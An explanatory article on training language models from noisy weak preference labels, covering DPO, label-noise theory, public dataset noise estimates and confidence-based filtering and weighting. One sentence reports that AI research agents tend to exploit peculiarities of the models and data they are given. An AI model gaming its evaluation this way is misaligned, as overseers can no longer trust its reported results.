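# Choosing training examples from noisy, weak preference labels: effects on generalisation, overfitting and answer quality

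## What are weak preference labels, and how do models learn from them?

Developers usually train language models, programs that write text one fragment at a time, in stages. A model learns first from a large body of text, then from example answers to prompts (supervised fine-tuning), and then from comparisons. In the last stage, an annotator, who may be a person or another model, marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards answers like the marked one. The prompt, the two answers and the mark form a preference pair, in which the marked answer is called chosen and the other rejected. The marks are weak labels if the annotator is less reliable than the trainer would like. Weak labels are cheap and plentiful, but a fair share of them mark the worse answer, so it matters which pairs the trainer uses.

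*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) gives an example in which two answers explain the term "random forest". A worker writing in a hurry described a natural forest missing from the maps, while a model described a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The worker who compared the answers chose the model's, so the label is right. Someone who had never met the term could easily have chosen the other answer, and the record would have had the same format, with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) defines a mislabelled pair as one where the rejected answer is actually better.

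### Where the labels come from

Paid human annotators labelled most of the older datasets. To study weaker labels, Ye and colleagues asked each worker to make 50 comparisons, spending only 30 seconds to a minute on each. Training on these labels went much as it had in simulations with reliable comparisons, and the researchers concluded that the task stays fairly easy even under time pressure.

Small models are worse annotators but cost far less. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) took models of 125 million and 500 million parameters, replaced the last layer with one that outputs a single score, and trained them on 30% of a human-labelled dataset. The small model then scored both answers in each of the remaining pairs and labelled the higher-scoring one as chosen. A larger student model learned from those labels.

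Estimates of the noise rate, the share of labels that mark the worse answer as better, vary widely. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, compiled figures from earlier work and found a usual range of 20 to 40%. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspect labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.44% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 38.97% in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's collection of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness) and 47.77% in SHP, a dataset of human preferences. The flagged labels are not verified mistakes. Cleanlab flags labels that a model rates as unlikely, so a dataset with many hard comparisons can be mistaken for a noisy one.

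When people disagree, it is also unclear what makes a label wrong. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that annotators disagree on over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. People don't always agree with themselves either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated in PRISM, a dataset of human preference scores, and found that the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs.

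### From a label to a training signal

A label records which answer won and nothing about by how much. To learn from it, the trainer needs some account of how labels arise, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score $r^*(x,y)$, and that the annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big).$$

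Here $\succ$ means "is preferable to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1 and 95% with a gap of 3.

A reward model is a network that tries to recover these scores. Write $r_\phi$ for its output, $\phi$ for its adjustable weights, $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. Training minimises

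$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it and $\log$ the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. In the older recipe, the policy (the language model that writes the answers) then trains by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

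Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model; their method goes by the initials DPO. They began with a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that best trades reward against drift is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of writing $y$ in reply to $x$, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. No one can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers share a prompt, so the $Z$ terms cancel. That leaves a loss in the policy alone:

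$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's weights, and $h_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is an answer's log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the policy is to write that answer than the reference model is, on a log scale. The implicit reward margin $m$ is positive when training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability more than the rejected answer's, relative to the reference model.

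Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy has a log-ratio of +2 for the chosen answer (about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model) and −3 for the rejected one (about a twentieth as likely). The margin is $m = 0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. The pair's effect on the policy depends on the gradient of the loss. Rafailov and colleagues show that training on this gradient makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, scaled by $\beta$ and a weight, $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.378 here.

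Now flip the label and leave everything else alone. The margin becomes −0.5, the loss 0.974 and the weight 0.622, and the push goes the other way. A wrong label that the student disagrees with therefore pulls about 1.65 times as hard as the right label would have. The imbalance grows as the student becomes surer of the correct answer:

| Student's margin for the truly better answer | Weight if the label is right | Weight if the label is wrong |
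|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.622 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.953 |

When labels are clean, this weighting is useful because it focuses training on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without it. But the weight depends only on the margin, so it is as high for a false label as for a true one that the model has yet to learn.

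If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels on a given kind of pair is wrong, the average push towards the better answer is $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(m)$, which simplifies to $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$. At a noise rate of 20%, the push reaches zero and the margin settles at $\log 4$, or about 1.39. With noise of this sort, the student still prefers the better answer, but less strongly than it would with clean labels. This holds only while the student treats similar pairs alike, because a student that memorises individual pairs can fit each false label separately.

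### Random flips, close calls and systematic errors

The harm done by wrong labels depends on both the noise rate and whether the errors are spread evenly across the pairs or concentrated in some of them. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) describes two simple cases. In the first, every label flips with the same probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the pair contains, as when an annotator clicks the wrong answer by accident.

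Their second case covers uncertainty between close answers. The annotator picks the better answer with probability $\sigma\big((r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l))/\omega\big)$, where $y_w$ is the truly better answer and $\omega$ measures how unsure the annotator is. With $\omega = 1$, the annotator mislabels about 5% of pairs with a quality gap of 3 and about 45% of pairs with a gap of 0.2. Most of these mistakes occur on pairs whose answers are similar in quality, so each does less harm than a random flip on a clear-cut pair.

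Systematic errors recur on the same kind of pair. For example, an annotator may always choose the longer answer, or judge a proof by its tone because they cannot follow it. Ye and colleagues expect most errors by small models and hurried people to be systematic, caused by failed reasoning or social bias, and warn that the standard remedies for random noise may not work on them. A person's errors may also change during a working session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in the rater's state distort labels systematically, and whether the distortion persists in the trained model.

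Pan and colleagues describe the difference between random and systematic errors using an error probability $\rho(x)$ that depends on the example. Under random flips, $\rho$ is the same everywhere, so if it is below one half, right labels outnumber wrong ones on every kind of pair. A systematic error can raise $\rho$ above one half on one kind of pair while the overall noise rate stays modest. On those pairs, the average push $\sigma(-m) - \rho$ is negative from the first step, when the margin $m$ is zero. The student then learns to prefer the wrong answer, and more data of the same kind strengthens that preference.

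Simulations rarely include labellers that are usually wrong on certain pairs. Gao and colleagues tested random flips, uncertain labels, and a flawed scorer meant to represent an imperfect reward model. The scorer adds a normally distributed error to each answer's true score, then picks the answer with the higher total. Because it draws a new error for every answer, it is right more often than not on every pair, unlike a real reward model with a fixed blind spot.

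### The weak-to-strong experiment

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect a student model to do better than an annotator who makes systematic mistakes. A large model has already learned a great deal in its first stage of training, so it doesn't need to learn the task from the labels. The labels only need to indicate which of the things it can already do is wanted. The paper also provided the experimental design that Ye and colleagues later extended to text generation.

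The team, at OpenAI, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label fresh examples. They fine-tuned a larger model on those weak labels, and then a second copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. From the three scores they computed the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student on weak labels} - \text{weak annotator}}{\text{student on correct labels} - \text{weak annotator}}.$$

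In a made-up example, the annotator scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 63%, and the same student trained on correct labels scores 80%. The student has recovered 3 points of the 20-point gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.15. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than the annotator, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. On 22 language-classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. In reward modelling, where the student had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when annotator and student were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues list this difference between the two kinds of task as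 an open question.

The students did show signs of imitation. They agreed with their annotators more often than the annotators were right, so they had copied some of the mistakes. When students were much larger than their annotators, accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose and then fell before the students had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have added around 5 percentage points of PGR, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. This is encouraging, but the annotators were small language models, and a student trained on human writing may find human mistakes easier to reproduce.

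Later work has exceeded the 10% figure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used newer open models, with a student of 4 billion parameters and an annotator of half a billion. On chat preferences, two researchers spent a week tuning known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents, which could devise their own methods and submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that a trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, brought no statistically significant improvement, and that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

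### Ways of choosing pairs, and two yardsticks

As one of their baselines, Wen and colleagues tuned a method that trains only on the labels the annotator was confident about. This is one of several selection rules in use.

Random selection draws pairs without regard to their labels, margins or difficulty, so it keeps the noise rate of the full set. Selection by annotator confidence keeps the pairs with the largest gap between the annotator's scores for the two answers. Afzali and colleagues rank pairs by the absolute difference between the small model's two scores and keep a top share, such as 30%. Selection by margin uses the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, with scores from a reward model or from the policy itself. A trainer may prefer large margins because those pairs are clear-cut, or small margins because those pairs are instructive. Iterative selection chooses pairs again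 after each round of training, using the updated model.

Confidence and margin carry different information. When a small model's scores produce the label, the chosen answer always has the higher score, so the confidence can be low but can't contradict the label. A margin from a different model can be negative, which means that model scores the rejected answer higher. Yeh and Li describe a cleaning method that trains reward models on the dataset, averages the margins they assign to each pair, and treats the pairs with the smallest average margins as mislabelled.

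Researchers mostly compare the rules using one of two measures. The first, pairwise accuracy, is the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. A policy does this when its implicit reward margin is positive, and the risk that Im and Li analyse is the share of pairs where the margin is not positive. Pairwise accuracy is reliable only if the held-out labels are. If a quarter of them are flipped at random, a model that always prefers the better answer scores about 75%, and if they share the annotator's systematic errors, a model scores higher by copying those errors.

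Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge rates the policy's own answer above a baseline's. A model can do better on pairwise accuracy and worse on win rate. Judges and baselines vary a good deal between papers. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the judge and the policy's own starting point as the baseline, while Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the answers with reference answers. Afzali and colleagues report a win rate over the starting model under the name "gold reward accuracy". Yeh and Li count ties along with wins, so a score of 50% in their results does not mean that two models are level.

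## How much label noise can training on a random sample absorb?

Random selection is the natural baseline for the other rules because it changes only the number of pairs. On average, a random sample has the same mix of topics, share of hard pairs and share of wrong labels as the pool it came from. If 30% of the labels in a large pool are wrong, about 95% of random samples of 1,000 pairs will have between 27% and 33% wrong. The harm from wrong labels depends on how it is measured. Randomly flipped labels can leave a model's ranking of answers almost intact while weakening its preferences and lowering the quality of its writing.

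### Ranking under random flips

Im and Li prove a guarantee about pairwise accuracy for a simplified task. Every prompt has the same two possible replies, each a single token (a word or part of one), and the model must learn which one suits each prompt. The network represents each prompt as an embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 in the Llama model they use). Each reply suits half the prompts, and the embeddings of the two halves cluster around different directions. The concentration $\gamma$ measures how tightly each half clusters around its direction, and $\phi$ is half the angle between the two directions.

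The picture fits the data in their experiments fairly well. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity between a prompt's embedding and the mean of its cluster is 0.96, where 1 means the two point in the same direction.

Classical theory mostly studies models trained until the loss is close to its minimum. Im and Li instead assume that training stops after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. This is closer to practice and makes noise easier to handle. At the start of training, correct and flipped labels produce gradients of equal size, so a flipped label cancels a correct one on a similar prompt. A flip rate of $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies the average gradient by $1-2\varepsilon$ but doesn't change its direction. Sampling error can still change the direction, by an amount that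 falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ pairs. If $1-2\varepsilon$ is large compared with that error, the model separates the two kinds of prompt almost as it would have with clean labels.

Their Theorem 3.3 states this more exactly. Suppose the clusters lie far enough apart and the noise rate satisfies

$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

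where $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors. Then, with a probability that approaches 1 as $N$ grows, the risk (the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly) is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the embedding and $c$ a constant. The noise rate doesn't appear in this second formula, so below the threshold the guarantee is as good with noisy labels as with clean ones. It depends heavily on concentration, though. With $d = 512$, the exponent is about −34 when $\gamma = 1$, which makes the risk negligible, and −0.75 when $\gamma = 1/8$, which guarantees almost nothing.

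At a 50% flip rate, the labels carry no information and the expected risk is one half. Im and Li show this by symmetry. Flipping labels with probability $1-\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$ produces models with exactly opposite predictions, so the expected risks at the two rates add up to 1. The symmetry also makes the curve of expected risk against noise rate nearly straight around 50%. On well-separated data, accuracy should therefore stay flat at first as noise increases, then fall steeply. A similar guarantee holds when the errors come from uncertainty between close answers, with a small correction that shrinks as embeddings get longer.

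The theorem can't be used to decide how many pairs to buy, because its formal version requires the two cluster directions to lie more than 156 degrees apart, and it permits an angle that wide only when $N$ exceeds about 26 billion. The way its requirements scale does carry over to practice. The number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, ignoring logarithms, so at a noise rate of 40% a trainer needs about 25 times as many pairs as with clean labels.

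Im and Li also ran experiments at ordinary sizes. They trained a linear model 100 times per setting on artificial clusters with 512 dimensions, and accuracy held up best when the clusters were concentrated and the sample was large. They then fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's datasets for testing model behaviour, one about a desire to remove safety precautions and the other about willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between parties that cannot communicate). They flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels in 5-percentage-point steps, trained for two passes through the data with DPO and two related losses, and averaged ten runs.

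The two behaviours decayed differently. Accuracy on acausal trades stayed high over a wider range of noise and then dropped more steeply near 50%. Accuracy on safety precautions settled into a straight-line decline much sooner. The researchers attribute this to separation, which they measure as the distance between the mean embeddings of the two kinds of prompt, and it varies with the model as well as with the data:

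| Model | Separation, safety precautions | Separation, acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

Flipped labels harmed the instruction-tuned model least on both behaviours and the 3-billion-parameter model most, although increasing separation beyond a certain point helped little. The same labels can therefore harm one model more than another. Im and Li suggest measuring separation before training and switching to a noise-aware method if it is low.

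These conditions are easy because the replies are short and fixed, the labels start out fairly clean, and the only measure is whether the model ranks two given replies correctly.

### What flips do to the strength of a preference

A model can keep the right order and still learn preferences that are too weak. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, work out by how much. Suppose a reliable annotator would prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $P^*$, and each label then flips with probability $\eta$. The recorded label favours $y_1$ if the annotator preferred it and the label stayed put, or if the annotator preferred $y_2$ and the label flipped. The total probability is

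$$P_\eta = P^*(1-\eta) + (1-P^*)\,\eta = P^* + (1-2P^*)\,\eta.$$

A model that minimises the average DPO loss matches the probabilities in its labels, so it learns the noisy preferences $P_\eta$ instead of the true preferences $P^*$ (the paper's Theorem 3.2). At 30% noise ($\eta = 0.3$), a true preference of 0.9 becomes $0.9 - 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.66$, and one of 0.55 becomes 0.52. The noise multiplies each preference's distance from one half by $1-2\eta$, so preferences for clear-cut pairs change the most in absolute terms.

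Liang and colleagues conclude that DPO does not tolerate noise, while Im and Li conclude that preference training can be robust to it. Both are right, because noise can shrink the margin between two answers without changing their ranking. As long as $\eta$ is below one half, $P_\eta$ stays on the same side of one half as $P^*$, so the ranking is preserved. But if noise lowers a preference from 0.9 to 0.66, DPO's implicit reward margin falls from 2.20 to 0.66, less than a third of its original size. A policy with smaller margins has moved less far from its starting point, so its own answers may improve less. Liang and colleagues also assume that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, whereas Im and Li assume that it stops early.

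Liang and colleagues tested the effect of label noise on writing. They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in three datasets and trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO. For the two dialogue datasets, GPT-4 compared the models' outputs with answers from an older OpenAI model. For TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts, it compared them with the dataset's own chosen summaries. Ties count as half a win.

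| Model and dataset | Win rate, no added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |

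With 40% added flips, the loss ranges from 4 points to nearly 22. These losses are serious, but on dialogue they are milder than in an earlier result cited by Liang and colleagues, in which 10% more noise could lower DPO's win rate by 30%. The loss is largest on summarisation, which Liang and colleagues attribute to it being the more objective task. This fits their theorem, since flips distort clear preferences more than doubtful ones. The different opponent on TL;DR may also contribute.

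The first column still includes the original labelling mistakes. If 20% of the labels were already wrong at random, flipping 40% of all labels would bring the total to 44%. Extra passes through the data generally made results worse. With 20% added flips, Llama-2-7B's win rate on TL;DR was 42.4% after one pass and 39.2% after three. Stopping training early is therefore an important condition of Im and Li's result.

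### How many clean pairs is a noisy set worth?

The factor $1-2e$, where $e$ is the share of wrong labels, also helps estimate roughly how much extra data makes up for label noise. Let $g_i$ be how far pair $i$, when correctly labelled, moves the model in the direction that improves it. Across pairs, $g_i$ has a small positive mean $\mu$ and a variance $v$ much larger than $\mu^2$, because any one pair reveals little about the general rule. A wrong label reverses this movement to $-g_i$, which is accurate at the start of training.

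If labels flip independently at rate $e$, the average push is $(1-2e)\mu$. Reversing a number doesn't change its square, so the variance stays close to $v$. Over $n$ pairs, the total push has a mean of $n(1-2e)\mu$ and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{nv}$. The ratio of signal to random variation is therefore

$$\frac{n(1-2e)\mu}{\sqrt{nv}} = \sqrt{n(1-2e)^2}\;\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

A clean set of $n'$ pairs has a ratio of $\sqrt{n'}\,\mu/\sqrt{v}$. This equals the noisy set's ratio when $n' = n(1-2e)^2$, so the noisy set is equivalent to that many clean pairs. The formula agrees with the scaling in Im and Li's theorem.

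Suppose a trainer has 10,000 pairs, of which 36% have the wrong label. They are worth $10{,}000(1 - 2 \times 0.36)^2 = 784$ clean pairs. A subset of 3,000 pairs with 20% wrong labels is worth $3{,}000(1 - 2 \times 0.2)^2 = 1{,}080$ clean pairs, so the smaller set is more useful. The two sets are worth the same when the subset's error rate $e$ satisfies $3{,}000(1 - 2e)^2 = 784$, which gives $e$ of about 24%.

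It matters what the subset competes against. A random 3,000 pairs from the same pool would be worth only 235, so if the budget allows just 3,000, any reduction in errors is a gain. To beat training on everything, the subset has to make up for the 7,000 pairs it leaves out. How clean it must be depends on the pool:

| Errors in the pool of 10,000 | Worth in clean pairs | Break-even error rate for a subset of 3,000 |
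|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,400 | cannot win |
| 20% | 3,600 | cannot win |
| 25% | 2,500 | 4% |
| 30% | 1,600 | 13% |
| 36% | 784 | 24% |
| 40% | 400 | 32% |

If fewer than about 23% of the labels in the pool are wrong, training on the whole pool works better than training on 30% of it, even if that 30% is perfectly labelled. Discarding fewer pairs is safer. If 30% of the labels in a pool of 10,000 pairs are wrong, dropping 2,000 pairs works better than keeping them all when at least 40% of the dropped labels are wrong.

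These estimates assume that flips are independent, that they occur at the same rate in every kind of pair, and that the subset has the same mix of pairs as the pool. A subset chosen by annotator confidence or margin is likely to break the last two assumptions. Suppose half the pool is mathematics and half is conversation, and the annotator is confident only about conversation. The 3,000 selected pairs may still be equivalent to 1,080 clean ones, but all of them are conversation. The full pool was equivalent to 392 clean pairs in each subject, so the student now has more conversation data but no mathematics data. Selected pairs may also be easier than the rest. The student would then learn more or less from each than from an average pair, and the count would be wrong even within a subject.

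When errors depend on content, more than half the labels on some kinds of pair can be wrong. $1-2e$ is then negative, but squaring it removes the sign. If 60% of the labels are wrong, 1,000 such pairs have the weight of 40 clean ones, but they train the model towards the worse answer. A random sample contains these pairs in roughly the same proportion as the full dataset, while selection by confidence may pick more of them if the annotator is confident in its mistakes. Im and Li expect their theorem to hold when each pair has its own flip rate, with $\varepsilon$ set to the average. That is reasonable if the rates don't depend on content. *CleanRM* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they don't, because the better answer is plain when the other one breaks an explicit instruction, but labels vary more when one answer is practical and the other empathetic.

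### How noisy are public datasets?

The exchange rate is only as accurate as the estimate of $e$, and published estimates come from indirect methods. Most of the rates in the table below are the Cleanlab estimates of Pan and colleagues. Im and Li take the 25–30% range for HH-RLHF from earlier work. According to Yeh and Li, the method there was to look for negative reward-model margins. The last column shows $(1-2e)^2$, the share of the signal that would remain if labels were flipped at random at the estimated rates.

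| Dataset | Annotator | Estimated errors | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and a language model | 1.44% | 94% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.58% | 86% |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 6.09% | 77% |
| HH-RLHF (reward models) | people | 25–30% | 16–25% |
| HH-RLHF (Cleanlab) | people | 38.97% | 5% |
| SHP | people | 47.77% | 0.2% |

For HH-RLHF, the choice of method changes the value of the data by a factor of three to five. Part of the gap may come from the label format. Pan and colleagues use labels on single answers rather than on pairs, so their figures aren't rates of flipped comparisons. A good answer can lose to a better one, so a tool that evaluates answers one at a time may flag a correct label as wrong. The figure for SHP is especially doubtful, since it would make 355,456 labels only as useful as about 700 clean ones.

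Reading the pairs by hand shows more clearly what the errors are. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for a subset of HH-RLHF in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*. Some labels were clearly wrong. In one pair, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked what else the assistant would recommend. The chosen answer kept discussing board games, while the rejected one suggested other activities.

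Much of the unreliability had other causes. The researchers traced 37% of disagreements among their own annotators to different thresholds (how serious a fault has to be before it counts), 29% to different criteria and 28% to subjective questions. In other pairs, both answers were harmful or misinformed, and the original annotators couldn't reject both, so they picked one more or less arbitrarily. Such labels are close to coin tosses, with $e$ near one half, so even a large number of them adds almost no information about which answer is better.

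A trainer also can't easily tell these cases apart afterwards. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that the available datasets typically contain the prompt, the answers and the label. Averaging over many labels removes disagreement only if they are all noisy readings of one stable preference, and a trainer can't establish that from such data. Yeh and Li report that without a ground truth for preferences, they could not measure how many wrong labels a cleaning method finds or how many correct ones it flags by mistake.

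In simulated control tasks, human preference labels can be checked against a ground truth, the reward computed by the simulator. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) makes this comparison in two datasets for Adroit, a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in the other. Random guesses would be wrong about half the time, so human labels can be less accurate than chance. The 60% rate suggests that people were judging the movements by something other than the reward. These rates may not transfer to language data.

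## Does training on the annotator's most confident labels beat training on all of them?

If an annotator's most confident labels are also its most accurate, a trainer can remove many wrong labels by keeping only the confident ones. This idea grew out of work on how useful a very small annotator can be when the trainer uses all its labels. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used DPO to fine-tune OPT-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters, on part of HH-RLHF and had it label the remaining pairs. In each pair, they marked as chosen the answer whose log-probability had risen more during training. They then trained larger student models to imitate the chosen answers, followed by DPO on the pairs.

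The students trained on weak labels did about as well as students trained on human labels for the same pairs. Tao and Li mainly measured gold reward, the average score that a large reward model gives to a student's answers. They also had GPT-4 compare the two kinds of student on 100 prompts, and the weak-label student won close to half the time for each of five student models. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so this comparison could miss a modest difference.

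The annotator agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. To find out whether the disagreements did any harm, Tao and Li trained a student with 1.3 billion parameters on different parts of the data:

| Training pairs | Agreement with human labels | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | – | about 2.2 |
| All weakly labelled pairs | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Only pairs where annotator and human agree | 100% | 4.78 |
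| Only pairs where they disagree | 0% | 4.01 |

Removing every label that contradicted a person brought no improvement. If the human labels were all correct and the disagreements were random flips, the agreeing pairs would be equivalent to about 13 times as many clean pairs as the full set. The lack of improvement is partly because the human labels are noisy too. On 44.3% of the disagreements, the large reward model scored the annotator's choice higher. If those scores are right, only the annotator was wrong on 22% of all pairs and only the human label was wrong on 17%, so the two sets of labels are fairly close in quality.

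The annotator and the human also disagreed mostly on pairs whose answers were close in quality. When they agreed, the chosen answer's gold reward was on average 2.27 higher than the rejected one's. When they disagreed, the gold reward of the annotator's choice was on average only 0.36 lower than that of the human's choice. When Tao and Li asked GPT-4 ten times to pick the better answer, it gave its majority verdict 84% of the time on pairs where the annotator and human agreed, and 66% of the time where they disagreed.

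In the last row of the table, the student gained 1.79 points from labels that all contradicted people. This gain is less remarkable than it looks, because it is measured against a model with no fine-tuning, and the student began by imitating the chosen answers. In the disagreeing pairs, the chosen answers had an average gold reward of 5.17 and the rejected ones 5.53, so imitating either set would probably have improved a model that started at 2.2.

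### From a score gap to a weight

Tao and Li count every weak label equally. Afzali and colleagues also use the gap between the annotator's two scores. Their annotator learns with the standard reward-model loss, so the logistic function of the gap is its own estimate of the chance that its label is right. They rescale this estimate to run from 0 to 1:

$$C = 2\left(\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12\right),$$

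where $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. A gap of 0.2 gives a confidence of 0.10, a gap of 1 gives 0.46 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91.

If the annotator's estimates are accurate, a label's chance of being wrong is $e = 1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, so $C = 1 - 2e$. Random flips multiply the average training signal by $C$, so confidence measures how much signal is left in a pair.

A trainer can use confidence as a filter, keeping the top 30% of pairs for example, or as a weight on every pair. Confidence-weighted DPO (CW-DPO) takes the second route and multiplies each pair's loss by its confidence:

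$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CW-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[C\,\log\sigma(m)\big],$$

where $m$ is the student's implicit reward margin.

In theory, weighting each pair by $C$ does at least as well as filtering, under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation of how many clean pairs a noisy set is worth. If pair $i$ has weight $w_i$, the total push towards better answers has a mean proportional to $\sum_i w_i(1-2e_i)$ and a standard deviation proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the ratio of mean to standard deviation is largest when $w_i$ is proportional to $1-2e_i$, which is $C$. The pool is then worth $\sum_i (1-2e_i)^2$ clean pairs. A filter can't do better, because it is a weighting that uses only the values 0 and 1.

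In the earlier example, the full pool of 10,000 pairs was worth 784 clean pairs, and a cleaner subset of 3,000 was worth 1,080. The other 7,000 pairs have an error rate of about 43%, and including them at a suitably low weight raises the total only to about 1,220. In this example, most of the benefit of weighting can therefore be had by simply leaving out the doubtful pairs.

All this depends on the confidence scores being accurate. Afzali and colleagues call their score well calibrated, but they don't test whether, for example, labels with a confidence of 0.5 are right 75% of the time.

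### What filtering and weighting achieved

The main filtering experiments used two combinations of models. OPT-125M labelled pairs for OPT-1.3B, and Qwen2.5-0.5B labelled them for Qwen2.5-7B. The scores below are win rates over the student's starting model, as judged by a reward model. Harmless and Helpful are the two parts of HH-RLHF.

| Student and data | Human labels | All weak labels | Top 50% | Top 40% | Top 30% | Weighted |
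|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, Harmless | 66.2 | 67.4 | 67.9 | 70.5 | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| OPT-1.3B, Helpful | 66.4 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 66.3 | 70.1 | 72.7 |
| OPT-1.3B, both | 64.4 | 65.9 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Harmless | 65.1 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
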